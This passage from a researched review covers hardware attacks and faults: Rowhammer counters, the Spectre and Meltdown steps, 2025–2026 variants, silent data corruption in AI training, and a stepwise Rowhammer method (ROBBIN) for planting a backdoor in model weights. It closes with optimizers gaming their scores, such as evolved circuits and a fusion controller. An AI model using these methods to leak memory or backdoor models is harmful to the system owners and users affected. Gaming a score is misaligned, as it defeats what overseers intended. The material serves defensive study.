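3. The controller may continue for up to 180 nanoseconds, long enough for three more activations. It then sends one, two or four special refresh commands.
4. Each command stops all requests on that memory channel for 350 nanoseconds, while the chip refreshes four rows near the hammered one and resets its counter.
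5. The chip must then receive at least one, two or four activations, matching the number of commands, before it can send another alert. This keeps alerts from blocking the memory completely.

Decoys do not help against PRAC, because activating one row has no effect on another row's counter. PRAC also addresses the problem behind Half-Double. According to Abgrall and colleagues, the chip adds to a row's count when it refreshes that row, so it tracks the disturbance that its own refreshes cause.

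The standard leaves many details to manufacturers, and mistakes in them can make chips vulnerable again. Resetting a counter, for example, is easy to get wrong. If a chip resets row 10's counter before refreshing row 11, the counter no longer reflects the disturbance that row 11 has already accumulated. An attacker could then hammer row 10 almost to the limit both before and after the reset, exposing row 11 to nearly twice the disturbance that the designer allowed for.

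Qu and Saileshwar (2026), in *AutoPRAC*, searched for such mistakes with model checking, in which software explores the possible states of a design. They described each version of PRAC as a machine with a finite number of states, assumed the worst possible attacker, and had the software look for any sequence of steps that broke a safety rule. The software found a flaw in how MOAT, a leading PRAC design, resets its counters. The flaw let an attacker make up to 34 activations beyond the Rowhammer threshold without detection.

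Thirty-four extra activations are only about 3% of a threshold of 1,000, and a designer who knows about them can lower the limit to compensate. The more serious problem is that experts had tested these designs with attack patterns they devised themselves and had missed this one. Model checking finds only attacks that the model can express, so it will miss RowPress if the model includes the number of activations but not the time a row stays open.

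### Alerts that reveal secrets and cause delays

PRAC prevents wrong results, but its alerts can reveal secrets because each one delays every program that uses the same memory channel. In simulations by Woo and Saileshwar, a program that timed its own reads measured delays of 545 nanoseconds during an alert with one refresh command and 1,669 nanoseconds with four. It could therefore detect that another program had activated some row often enough to trigger an alert.

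If two programs have data in the same row, one can learn exactly how often the other activated it. Suppose an alert occurs at 500 activations. If a spy triggers it after activating the row 100 times, the victim must have activated it 400 times. In the simulations, this revealed bits of an encryption key in under 200 encryptions, although only for a type of encryption software already known to be vulnerable to such spying. Turning PRAC off would stop the leak but bring Rowhammer back. Woo and Saileshwar instead propose refreshing the most heavily activated rows at fixed times, whatever programs are doing. This slowed programs by 3.4% at a Rowhammer threshold of 1,024.

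Alerts are also a problem for computers that must meet deadlines, such as those in aircraft and medical devices. Engineers calculate the longest time each task can take and plan around it. In the attack simulated by Abgrall and colleagues, a low-priority task activates many rows until their counters are close to the limit. Ordinary reads by a more important task then trigger the alerts. The resulting refreshes add to other rows' counters and can cause further alerts. The attack delayed tasks by up to 200% of their calculated worst-case time. The team derived a new bound that includes these delays, so engineers can still guarantee deadlines if they allow more time.

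### Whether PRAC can settle the matter

The case for PRAC is that it leaves no rows untracked, and TRRespass, Blacksmith and Phoenix all depended on untracked rows. Marazzi and colleagues think future memory must have a principled defence, such as a counter for every row. Google, which helped to develop the standard, calls PRAC a reliable way to address Rowhammer. Unlike TRR, PRAC has an optional test mode that lets outsiders check whether the counters work. The flaws found so far are in particular designs, and manufacturers can correct them.

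One objection is that alerts slow programs down. Woo and Saileshwar report that the number of activations needed for a flip fell from 69,200 in 2013, counted for each hammered row, to about 4,800 in 2020. As that number falls further, alerts must come after fewer activations. If a program activates one row every 50 nanoseconds and triggers an alert every 500 activations, each 350-nanosecond stall follows 25 microseconds of work and takes up about 1.4% of the time. With an alert every 50 activations, stalls take up about 12%.

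A more fundamental problem with PRAC is that its activation counts only approximate the charge a cell has lost. Olgun and colleagues found that a row's threshold can change over time, so a limit that was safe during testing may later be too high. RowPress also makes the count misleading, though a designer could correct for this by increasing the count according to how long a row stays open. ColumnDisturb is harder to fix, because refreshing four nearby rows does not protect cells much farther along the same bitline. PRAC should therefore stop attacks that evade a small tracker, but it may not protect against effects that its counters do not measure. Cojocar and Leong think Rowhammer is unlikely ever to be solved completely, and recommend several layers of defence.

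PRAC is optional in DDR5 and works only if both the memory and the memory controller support it. Google wrote that current DDR5 systems lacked it, while Abgrall and colleagues say that some recent commercial memory already includes it. Both can be true, because a computer may not use the counters in its memory. Owners of older machines cannot add the counters without replacing the memory.

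## How Spectre and Meltdown leak secrets from correct programs, from 2018

Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks published in January 2018, let a program learn data it has no permission to read. They don't change that data, unlike Rowhammer, which lets a program change data it has no permission to write. Spectre and Meltdown exploit the methods processors use to avoid waiting for memory, and they work even on processors that give the right result for every instruction.

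### Why processors run instructions early

A read from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. When a processor reads an address, it copies the surrounding block of memory, called a line and usually 64 or 128 bytes long, into the cache, which makes the next read from that line much quicker. Programs on the same processor share some of its caches, so one program can sometimes tell whether another has used a line by timing its own read of that line.

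While one instruction waits for data, the processor runs later ones that don't depend on it. At a branch, however, a result that hasn't arrived determines which instruction comes next. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Spectre Attacks* that the processor then saves its registers, predicts the outcome from what happened at earlier branches, and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction was right, it keeps the results and saves time. If not, it restores the registers and starts again on the correct path. This is called speculative execution, and it can run far past the branch. On one laptop, the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions between the branch and the reads that leaked the secret.

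The processor doesn't restore the cache, so a line that it fetched on the wrong path stays there. Designers considered this harmless because the cache affects only speed.

### A bounds check that comes too late

Suppose a program holds a list of 16 public numbers. A user supplies a position, and the program checks that it is within the list. If so, the program reads the number there and uses it to choose an entry in a second table, which the user can also read. Spectre extracts a secret byte from elsewhere in the program's memory as follows:

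1. The attacker supplies valid positions many times, so the processor learns to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker clears the table and the length of the list from the cache, then supplies position 5,000. The program keeps a secret byte at that address, with the value 84.
3. The check has to wait for the length to arrive from main memory. Meanwhile the processor predicts that the check will pass, reads the 84, and fetches entry 84 of the table.
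4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards both reads and restores its registers, and the program rejects the request, as it should.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the table's 256 entries. Only entry 84 is fast, so the secret is 84.

Spectre can leak secrets from a program that has no bug and includes the right check. Kocher and colleagues used it to read about 10 kilobytes a second on a laptop. They also wrote JavaScript that read private memory from the Chrome process running it.

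The second version of the attack, known as Spectre v2, uses indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs. The processor predicts the destination from earlier jumps, but the predictor saves space by recording only part of each address. A jump in the attacker's program can therefore set the prediction for a jump in the victim's. The victim then briefly runs instructions elsewhere in its own code, which the attacker chose because they leave a trace of a secret in the cache.

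### A forbidden read

Meltdown bypasses the hardware's permission check. In 2018, operating systems kept the kernel in every program's address space to make switching to it fast, and marked it off limits. On Linux, the kernel's part of the address space included all the computer's physical memory.

If a program reads a forbidden address, the processor raises an exception, and the program never receives the value. But vulnerable processors passed the value to the next few instructions before they acted on the failed permission check. Those instructions could use the value to choose which table entry to load, as in Spectre, and the entry stayed in the cache after the processor discarded the instructions' results.

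In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) first tested whether such a trace would survive. Their program raised an exception just before an instruction that would have read page 84 of a table. The exception should have kept that instruction from running, but when they timed reads of all 256 pages, only page 84 was fast. The full attack read up to 503 kilobytes a second, enough to copy 16 gigabytes in about nine hours. It worked on Intel processors made since 2010, while Spectre also worked on AMD and ARM processors.

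### What the instruction set leaves out

After either attack, every register and every byte of memory holds exactly what the instruction set architecture (ISA) specifies. Lipp and colleagues write that at this level "no security problem arises". But the ISA does not describe everything an observer can see.

*Spectre is here to stay* (McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) expresses this with a function that maps many internal states of a processor to the same ISA state, like the representation R in Horsman and colleagues' diagram. In the Spectre example, a processor with entry 84 in its cache and one with entry 12 have the same ISA state, but their next reads will take different amounts of time. A program with a clock can turn that difference back into an ordinary number. McIlroy and colleagues, who worked on Chrome at Google, call these vulnerabilities design flaws rather than bugs, because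 the chips work as their designers intended.

It is debatable whether this is a case of physics breaking software. A processor that leaks through Spectre is following its logical design, unlike a circuit disrupted by a particle strike. McIlroy and colleagues derived the leak from a purely mathematical model, a deterministic machine with hidden state and a step counter. By their argument, a software emulator that takes similar shortcuts could leak in the same way.

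The immediate cause of Spectre and Meltdown is the microarchitecture, the chip's internal organization, which lies between the transistors and the ISA. Both are leaks in an abstraction layer rather than physical faults like Rowhammer. Physics still contributes in two ways. Processors need caches and prediction because main memory is physically slow, and the attacker learns the secret by measuring elapsed time, a physical quantity that the ISA doesn't specify.

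### The fixes and what they cost

The main fix for Meltdown, KAISER (later called kernel page-table isolation), already existed. Researchers had developed it to stop programs from locating the kernel in memory. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that KAISER essentially removes the kernel from each program's address space, so programs can't use Meltdown to read it.

The slowdown depends on how often a program calls the kernel, since each call now requires switching page tables. Suppose, for illustration, that this adds 0.2 microseconds to each call. A program would then lose 0.2% of its time at 10,000 calls a second and 10% at 500,000.

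Kernel page-table isolation does nothing against Spectre, and it didn't stop every successor of Meltdown. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) was the first attack on the processor's store buffer, and it recovered data that the kernel had recently written.

Spectre has no single fix. McIlroy and colleagues tried several mitigations in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measured the slowdown on the Octane benchmark.

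| Defence in V8 | How it works | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fences | An instruction at every branch makes the processor wait | 2.8 times |
| Retpolines | A special sequence replaces each indirect jump, so that the processor doesn't use the predictor the attacker has trained | 1.52 times |
| Array masking | Arithmetic forces a bad position to 0 | 10% |
| Poisoning | Similar arithmetic protects every read that follows a check | 19% |

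Masking works because these processors predict branches but not the results of arithmetic. The program multiplies the position by 1 if it is within the list and by 0 if it isn't, so position 5,000 becomes 0 even on a mispredicted path. In normal execution the multiplication never changes the position, so a compiler may remove it as useless. This happened in V8, where a new optimization accidentally deleted some of the Spectre defences. The early version of the SWIFT compiler had removed its protective copies for the same reason.

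Browser makers also made their clocks less precise, but this only slows an attacker down. The difference between finding data in the fastest cache and in the next one is about 3 nanoseconds, too small to measure with a clock that ticks every 1,000 nanoseconds. If the attacker repeats the measurement 334 times, the differences add up to more than one tick. McIlroy and colleagues still read over 10 bytes a second from JavaScript with a coarse clock. The attacker may not need a clock on the same machine, since *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes cloud leaks that an attacker measures with remote timers.

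Chrome eventually switched to site isolation, which runs pages from different sites in separate processes. A page may still be able to read all the memory in its own process, but that memory should no longer contain another site's secrets. The main drawback is higher memory use, because the browser has to run more processes.

### Whether a programming language can keep a secret

Chrome's engineers made this change because they concluded that no programming language could enforce confidentiality on existing processors. According to McIlroy and colleagues, speculation defeats type and bounds checks in most languages that give programs a clock. An attacker can write a procedure that passes every check and returns any chosen bit in the same address space. McIlroy and colleagues call this procedure the "universal read gadget", and they built working versions in JavaScript and WebAssembly, another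 language for web pages.

The lamp attack on Java flipped a bit to make the machine treat an integer as a pointer. Speculation can cause the same confusion without any hardware fault. In Spectre variant 4, the processor predicts that a read doesn't depend on a recent write, so it briefly uses the old value at that address. If the old value was an integer that the attacker chose and the new one is a pointer, the processor uses the integer as a pointer, and the attacker can direct it to any address in the process.

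McIlroy and colleagues wrote that this variant "defeats everything we could think of". To protect just one kind of temporary storage, they would have had to redesign much of their compiler, and the browser also contained millions of lines of C++ that needed protection.

Their argument is strong, but it applies to code that shares an address space and to the processors of the time, and doesn't show that every possible processor must leak. Kocher and colleagues had already proposed a different remedy in 2018, which was to extend the ISA to specify what a chip may and may not reveal.

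### Contracts about what a chip may reveal

Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, made this proposal precise. A contract lists the things that a program's execution may reveal, such as the addresses it reads. Let T(p, s) be that list when program p starts in state s, and let O(p, s) be everything an attacker can observe in the hardware. A processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of starting states s and s′,

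if T(p, s) = T(p, s′), then O(p, s) = O(p, s′)

In other words, if two runs look the same according to the contract, an attacker must not be able to tell them apart.

Suppose a user asks for position 20 in the list of 16 numbers. The memory there holds 0 in state s and 1 in state s′. The second table has one entry every 64 bytes, so if the processor mispredicts the bounds check, it fetches byte 0 of that table in s and byte 64 in s′. The two fetches put different lines in the cache, so the attacker can tell the states apart. The comparison table shows how two contracts treat this case.

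| What the contract lists | List for s | List for s′ | Does the processor keep the contract here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches and addresses in normal execution | Check fails | Check fails | No, because the lists match but the caches differ |
| The same, plus those on mispredicted paths | Check fails, position 20, byte 0 | Check fails, position 20, byte 64 | Yes, because the lists already differ |

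Ordinary speculating processors satisfy only the second, weaker contract, so programmers must either keep secrets away from position 20 or add an instruction that blocks speculation. A simple processor that doesn't speculate satisfies the first contract, so programmers can ignore mispredicted paths, but it is slower.

Guarnieri and colleagues also compared several proposed hardware defences, which delay some or all speculative reads. These protect data that a program reads only during speculation, which is enough to stop a malicious web page from reading outside its own area of memory if the usual bounds checks are in place. They don't fully protect an encryption program, because it reads its own key in normal execution, and a mispredicted branch may then use the key as an address.

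This is a good answer to McIlroy and colleagues for future processors. A language could enforce confidentiality on a chip with a strong enough contract, and a compiler could add the missing protection on a chip with a weaker one. For existing chips their conclusion still holds, because a contract helps only if somebody has checked that the chip satisfies it, and manufacturers keep their designs secret. A contract also covers only the observations it specifies. Guarnieri and colleagues modelled an attacker who sees caches, predictors and part of the queue of pending instructions, but not one who measures power consumption.

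Researchers have since developed ways to check hardware designs against contracts, as in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024). Later work includes *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) and *SCHERI* (2026). *SCHERI* is about provably secure speculation on CHERI, a type of processor that attaches permissions to pointers.

### Attacks and fixes in 2025 and 2026

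Most of the recent attacks are forms of Spectre v2. Manufacturers had tried to stop it with domain isolation, which prevents jumps in one domain, such as a user's program, from affecting predictions in another, such as the kernel. Earlier attacks had broken this isolation, but researchers generally blamed flaws in its implementation.

*Training Solo*, by Wiebing and Giuffrida, showed that even perfect isolation would not be enough, because an attacker can get the kernel to train its own predictor. Linux lets ordinary users supply small filters, for example to select network packets, and the kernel runs them. A suitable filter makes the kernel perform jumps that cause the processor to mispredict a later kernel jump. The attack read kernel memory at up to 17 kilobytes a second on some Intel processors.

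Wiebing and Giuffrida also found two hardware flaws that broke the isolation itself. Both let direct jumps, whose destinations are fixed, train the predictions for indirect jumps. Manufacturers responded with new instructions, changes to operating systems and updates to the processors' internal code.

Some of the existing defences didn't match their descriptions. Intel's documentation describes a feature of its newest chips as an older defence that is always on, but the two behaved differently in tests. AMD's version of domain isolation was stricter than people believed, since it turned off all speculation at the kernel's indirect jumps. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports another attack that crosses privilege boundaries with all Spectre defences on. Its demonstration uses eBPF, which runs programs inside the Linux kernel and is off by default for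 ordinary users because of earlier attacks.

In *VMScape*, Graf, Rüegge and colleagues (2026) attacked the boundary between a cloud customer's virtual machine and the host computer. The security company Kaspersky points out that earlier attacks of this kind assumed the attacker already had malware on the host, which would mean the host was already compromised. VMScape needs only a malicious virtual machine. According to OODA Loop's *VMScape*, the attack affects AMD's Zen processors and older Intel ones, and extracted a disk encryption key within about 18 minutes at 32 bytes a second. At that speed it can read only about 35 kilobytes in 18 minutes, so it has to locate the key rather than copy all of the memory.

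In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT exploited a gap in a Linux defence called Safe RET, which cleans up a predictor just before the kernel returns from a function. Only two instructions separate the cleaning from the return, but the attacker times a hardware interrupt to arrive in between, and the interrupt's handler code spoils the predictor again. 凤凰网's *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026) ("AMD warns of a new flaw that reads the password file in 18 minutes") reports that in five of ten attempts the attack found and read the file of password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker still has to crack. The team demonstrated the full attack on a Zen 2 processor, and AMD lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected. Linux has a patch. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, writes that AMD issued a fix while Intel preferred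 to pay a bounty.

The same month, researchers in Germany and Belgium showed that commercial RISC-V chips are vulnerable to all major variants of Spectre. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that software defences for other processors don't carry over directly to RISC-V.

| Attack | What it read | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Meltdown (2018) | Kernel memory on Intel | up to 503,000 |
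| Spectre (2018) | Memory of the victim's process | about 10,000 |
| Training Solo (2025) | Kernel memory on Intel | up to 17,000 |
| VMScape | Host memory in a cloud | 32 |
| Spectre on RISC-V (2026) | Kernel memory on a Xuantie C910 | 338 |
| Safe RET attack (2026) | Kernel memory on AMD | 5.47 |

Even the slowest of these could read a 32-byte key in about six seconds once the attacker knew its address. But the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, so shared servers are at much greater risk than a computer that runs only trusted programs.

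Web browsers are an exception because they constantly run code from strangers. In September 2026, the Amsterdam research group VUSec, which had also produced Training Solo, published Branch Target Reuse. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the attack's targets as the just-in-time compilers in browsers, language runtimes and the operating system kernel. These compilers translate programs into machine code while the programs run. The attack can leak the hash of a Linux administrator's password in minutes, according to *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026).

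### Whether AI has found new attacks

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of an AI system discovering a new Spectre-type attack. In May, *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically studied using language models to find side channels, which are unintended routes by which information escapes, and proposed agents for the task. *uGen* (2026) uses AI agents to write demonstrations of microarchitectural attacks, and *ProcReverser* (2026) uses them to work out how a processor behaves internally. Automated searches that don't use language models are older. For example, Revizor tests real processors against contracts like those of Guarnieri and colleagues.

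AI is already finding serious flaws in the software closest to the hardware. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes one that the company found with an internal model in EDK II, the open-source project on which most server firmware is based. The model could read EDK II's code, but processor designs are mostly secret, so an AI system looking for a flaw like Spectre would usually have to infer the design from experiments on the chip.

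## Hardware faults inside AI systems, 2019 to 2026

Error-correcting memory can repair a number that changes in storage, but it cannot detect that the processor calculated the number wrongly. Engineers use the term "silent data corruption" for a wrong result that raises no error. Companies with very large data centres began searching for it systematically in the late 2010s, and it has since become an expensive problem in AI training.

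### Processor cores that miscalculate

A modern processor contains many cores, each of which runs instructions independently. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how one bad core at Facebook, now Meta, made files disappear from a database. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size, and on one machine the answer was sometimes 0. The software then treated the file as empty and wrote nothing. The machine's logs showed no fault. Engineers eventually found that core 59 always gave 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53, although it correctly gave 142 for 1.1^52. For 1.1^107 it gave 32,809 instead of 26,854.

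Unlike a soft error, this kind of mistake recurs when the core repeats the calculation. It comes from a defect in the silicon, which may date from manufacturing or develop as the chip wears. Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of bad processors, or very roughly one in a thousand. Meta (2025) gave the same ratio for silent data corruption, compared with one in a million for soft errors. Neither figure is tied to a period of time, so they can't be converted into FIT rates like those for memory chips.

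Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported similar cores in *Cores that don't count* (2021) and called them "mercurial". They found a few such cores per several thousand machines. One core encrypted data incorrectly, but exactly reversed the error when decrypting. A test that did both on that core would pass, but decrypting the data on any other machine would produce gibberish.

Most system software assumes that a core either works correctly or stops. A mercurial core violates this assumption because it keeps running and gives wrong answers. The defect may affect only one component of the core, so a small change to a program can make errors much more or less common.

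### Why ordinary tests miss bad chips

Manufacturers test every chip, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An instruction that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. A defect may also appear only at certain temperatures, voltages or clock speeds.

GPUs can also become defective with age. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's model-training clusters. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year later. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts looked normal on the defective GPUs.

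Standard stress tests missed over 60% of the defective GPUs. This figure covers only GPUs that the engineers eventually confirmed as defective, so the true share could be higher. Some of the faults were extremely rare. If a fault appears with probability p each time a test runs, the chance of catching it in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The rarest fault appeared about once in 100 million replays of the work that had exposed it, so a million replays would have only a 1% chance of catching it. Closer observation can also hide a fault. Two of the GPUs made fewer errors when the engineers recorded intermediate results, probably because the recording changed the timing.

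ByteDance therefore replays the training steps that went wrong, with the same data, on two groups of machines and compares short fingerprints of the results. This works only if healthy machines produce identical results, bit for bit, so the software has to fix the order in which they add numbers, because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). The method has found 40 defective GPUs and adds less than 4% to the running time.

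### Interruptions in large training runs

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. At each step, thousands of GPUs each process different text and calculate a gradient, which specifies how to change each weight to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. The GPUs combine their gradients before updating the weights, so one faulty GPU can affect the whole model. If a GPU fails outright, all the GPUs usually have to stop and restart from a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

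Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It attributed only six to silent data corruption.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. In a run on about 32,000 GPUs, 37 of 678 unexpected interruptions (5.5%) came from silent data corruption or other numerical failures. The earlier share was 1.4%, but the newer category is broader, so the figures don't show that corruption became more common. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

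Meta expects a failure of some kind every 18 minutes when training on 100,000 GPUs. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80% by letting the unaffected groups of GPUs continue while the failed group restarts.

### What a faulty server does to a model

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They trained the same model on each of these and on a healthy server, using software that makes healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

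Even on the worst server, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size. The loss was nearly identical to the healthy server's, but the weights drifted steadily away, so the faulty servers were producing a different model that seemed just as good judged by its loss.

The team also fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those trained on the healthy server, and their answers differed no more than if the model had seen its training data in another order. But on one server the loss spiked near the end of one task, and the finished model's accuracy was zero, compared with 91% on the healthy server. The loss also spiked on two other servers in the middle of the same task, but training recovered.

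Software bugs can also cause spikes, and engineers usually look for those first. Engineers at ByteDance restarted one job from the same checkpoint until they had ten runs. At least six had spikes, some at different steps, while others ran normally. A bug would usually cause a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and found a defective GPU.

The size of a loss spike is a poor guide to lasting harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted calculations in two small language models. Errors in the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to had little immediate effect on the loss but caused some of the largest deviations at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward calculation caused bigger disturbances that faded. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*,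 Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) instead look for suspicious changes to the weights and repeat the latest step if they find one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

### One flipped bit in a weight

The harm from a bit flip depends mostly on which bit it hits. A common 16-bit format, float16, stores a weight as a sign bit s, a five-bit exponent e and a ten-bit fraction m:

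weight = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

The weight 0.046875 has s = 0, e = 10 (01010 in binary) and m = 512. The table shows the effect of flipping some of its bits.

| Bit flipped | New weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.046875 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.046906 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.03125 |
| Sign | −0.046875 |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.75 |
| Exponent bit worth 8 | 0.00018 |
| Exponent bit worth 16 | 3,072 |

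The last flip changes e from 10 to 26, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, so flipping it usually makes the weight very large. Suppose an artificial neuron multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input is 1 and every weight is about 0.05 or −0.05, with either sign equally likely, the total will usually be between −3 and 3. If one of the weights becomes 3,072, the total will be about 3,072, and the other weights will barely affect it.

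Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits, and flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the value, which does much less damage. To limit the damage from bit flips during training, Xia and colleagues scale the gradients up by a power of two, so that more of the vulnerable bits are already 1.

Lin and colleagues targeted the top exponent bit in their Rowhammer attack, GPUHammer. On an Nvidia A6000 that users share by taking turns, they arranged for another user's model to occupy a memory row with a weak cell. A single flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, no better than random guessing among 1,000 categories. All five models they tested fell below 1%. Error correction would have repaired this flip, but it can slow the GPU by up to 10%.

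### Why most random flips do little

GPUHammer's attackers chose which bit to flip, whereas a random flip in a float16 weight hits the top exponent bit only one time in 16, and most of the other bits matter much less. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected errors into language models' calculations as the models ran. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one model scored 63% when the top exponent bit flipped and between 80% and 93% when any other bit did.

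*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found a similar pattern in 32-bit calculations. In two language models, flips of the top exponent bit caused silent corruption 26 and 96 times as often as flips of low-order bits. The adjacent sign bit mattered far less, because later layers rescale their inputs and often mask a change of sign.

Random bit flips can still occasionally ruin a model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in a small language model, damaging about one weight in 400. The weights were 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. Most of the 500 trials gave nearly normal results, but 26 (5.2%) failed catastrophically. The study traced such failures to individual bits that could each cause a failure alone.

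A single bit flip can also severely damage larger models. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping one random exponent bit in the first five blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion weights, cut its accuracy to 6%. In another test, accuracy fell to zero even though the affected weight was in a part of the model that processed only about 4% of the words or word fragments. The model probably carried the corrupted values forward when it processed later words. The bits were chosen at random only from the exponents, so the results are consistent with most bit flips being harmless.

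### Planting a backdoor

Users soon notice when a model produces nonsense. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture.

Earlier Rowhammer backdoors started from the bits the attacker would ideally flip. But hammering also flips other bits, and the extra flips can damage the model. OneFlip, an attack that needs only one chosen flip, left one classifier with an accuracy of 64% on the most vulnerable of three memory modules. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, start instead from the flips that the memory can actually produce:

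1. The attacker hammers the memory to map which cells flip and in which direction. After about 500 refresh cycles, the pattern becomes reproducible.
2. A program scores each bit of the model by how much flipping it would help the backdoor.
3. For each promising page of weights, the program tries out the 20 most suitable pages of memory, applying every flip that would occur there. It keeps the placement that helps the backdoor most without reducing ordinary accuracy too far.
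4. The attacker gets the operating system to put the weights in those places, then hammers.

On all three modules, the backdoored models misclassified about 90% of the pictures with the trigger as the attacker intended. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 90–94% but stayed above 83%. However, in tests on one module, the trigger fooled the smaller model 49% or 62% of the time without any flips, depending on the number format. The flips raised this to 90% or 95%.

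The attacker also needs a copy of the model and the ability to run programs on the same machine. Roy and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models to future work. As a defence, they suggest keeping weights out of pages with vulnerable cells. Doing so reduced the trigger to its original strength, but pages with vulnerable cells made up between 7% and 61% of the memory, depending on the module.

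### Behaviour stored as charge

A hardware fault can change what an AI system does without changing its code. What a model has learned and how it tends to respond depend on its weights, which are held as charges in memory cells while the model is running. A bit flip in an ordinary program's code may create an invalid instruction and crash the program, but almost any pattern of bits in a weight is a valid number, so a damaged model usually keeps running.

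Checking the stored model may miss such a change. Roy and colleagues point out that their flips exist only in the copy in memory, so an auditor who loads the model from disk gets a clean one. Reloading also removes the backdoor. Comparing the weights in memory with the original file would reveal the change, but not a defective core that makes mistakes with the correct weights. Detecting that requires repeating the calculation on another machine and comparing the answers.

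## What happens when an optimizer is scored on real hardware, 2014 to 2026

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a powerful search may return a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. He gave two evolved circuits as examples, Thompson's tone detector and the evolved radio. He was answering people who hoped that "tool AIs", which would only search for solutions and have no goals of their own, would be safe.

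Some details in Bostrom's account do not match the experiments. Bird and Layzell found that the radio circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, but Bostrom wrote that they amplified signals from nearby computers to produce the desired oscillation. Some circuits used an oscilloscope only as a path to earth, whereas Bostrom wrote that they sensed whether it was monitoring them. For the tone detector, Bostrom repeated an estimate that a human design would have been ten to a hundred times larger. That figure is not in the 1996 paper, where Thompson claimed only that the circuit used "significantly less silicon area" and admitted that a brilliant designer might prove this wrong. Bostrom's main point still holds, and the radio illustrates it better if the circuits failed at their task.

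*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions and published in a journal in 2020, lists the tone detector among valid solutions that exceeded expectations, not among exploited bugs. That is fair because the circuit did what Thompson wanted. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, came out in August 2026 with 26 stories. It says that the radio's designers, Bird and Layzell, withheld capacitors to force a non-obvious solution. But they also had a practical motive, because large capacitors are hard to build into chips.

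The radio is the only one of the sequel's 26 stories in which a stray physical effect raised the score. The closest of the others is about a fusion reactor controller that stabilized the plasma with magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The coils were ordinary equipment, though, and the score left out the strain. Most of the remaining stories are about games, simulators, human judges and test software. Both collections include stories because they were surprising, so they show that such exploits happen but not how often.

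### The argument in steps

The argument from evolved hardware to AI has three steps:

1. A search keeps the candidates with the highest scores.
2. On real hardware a score is a measurement, and everything between the candidate and the measuring instrument can affect it, including the wiring, the temperature, the power supply and the test program.
3. The search can therefore select any effect that raises the score, whether or not the designer's model includes it.

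The third step requires candidates to differ in how much they benefit from the effect, since a warm day that raises every score equally doesn't change their ranking. The effect must also be steady enough to help the same candidate, or its descendants, more than once.

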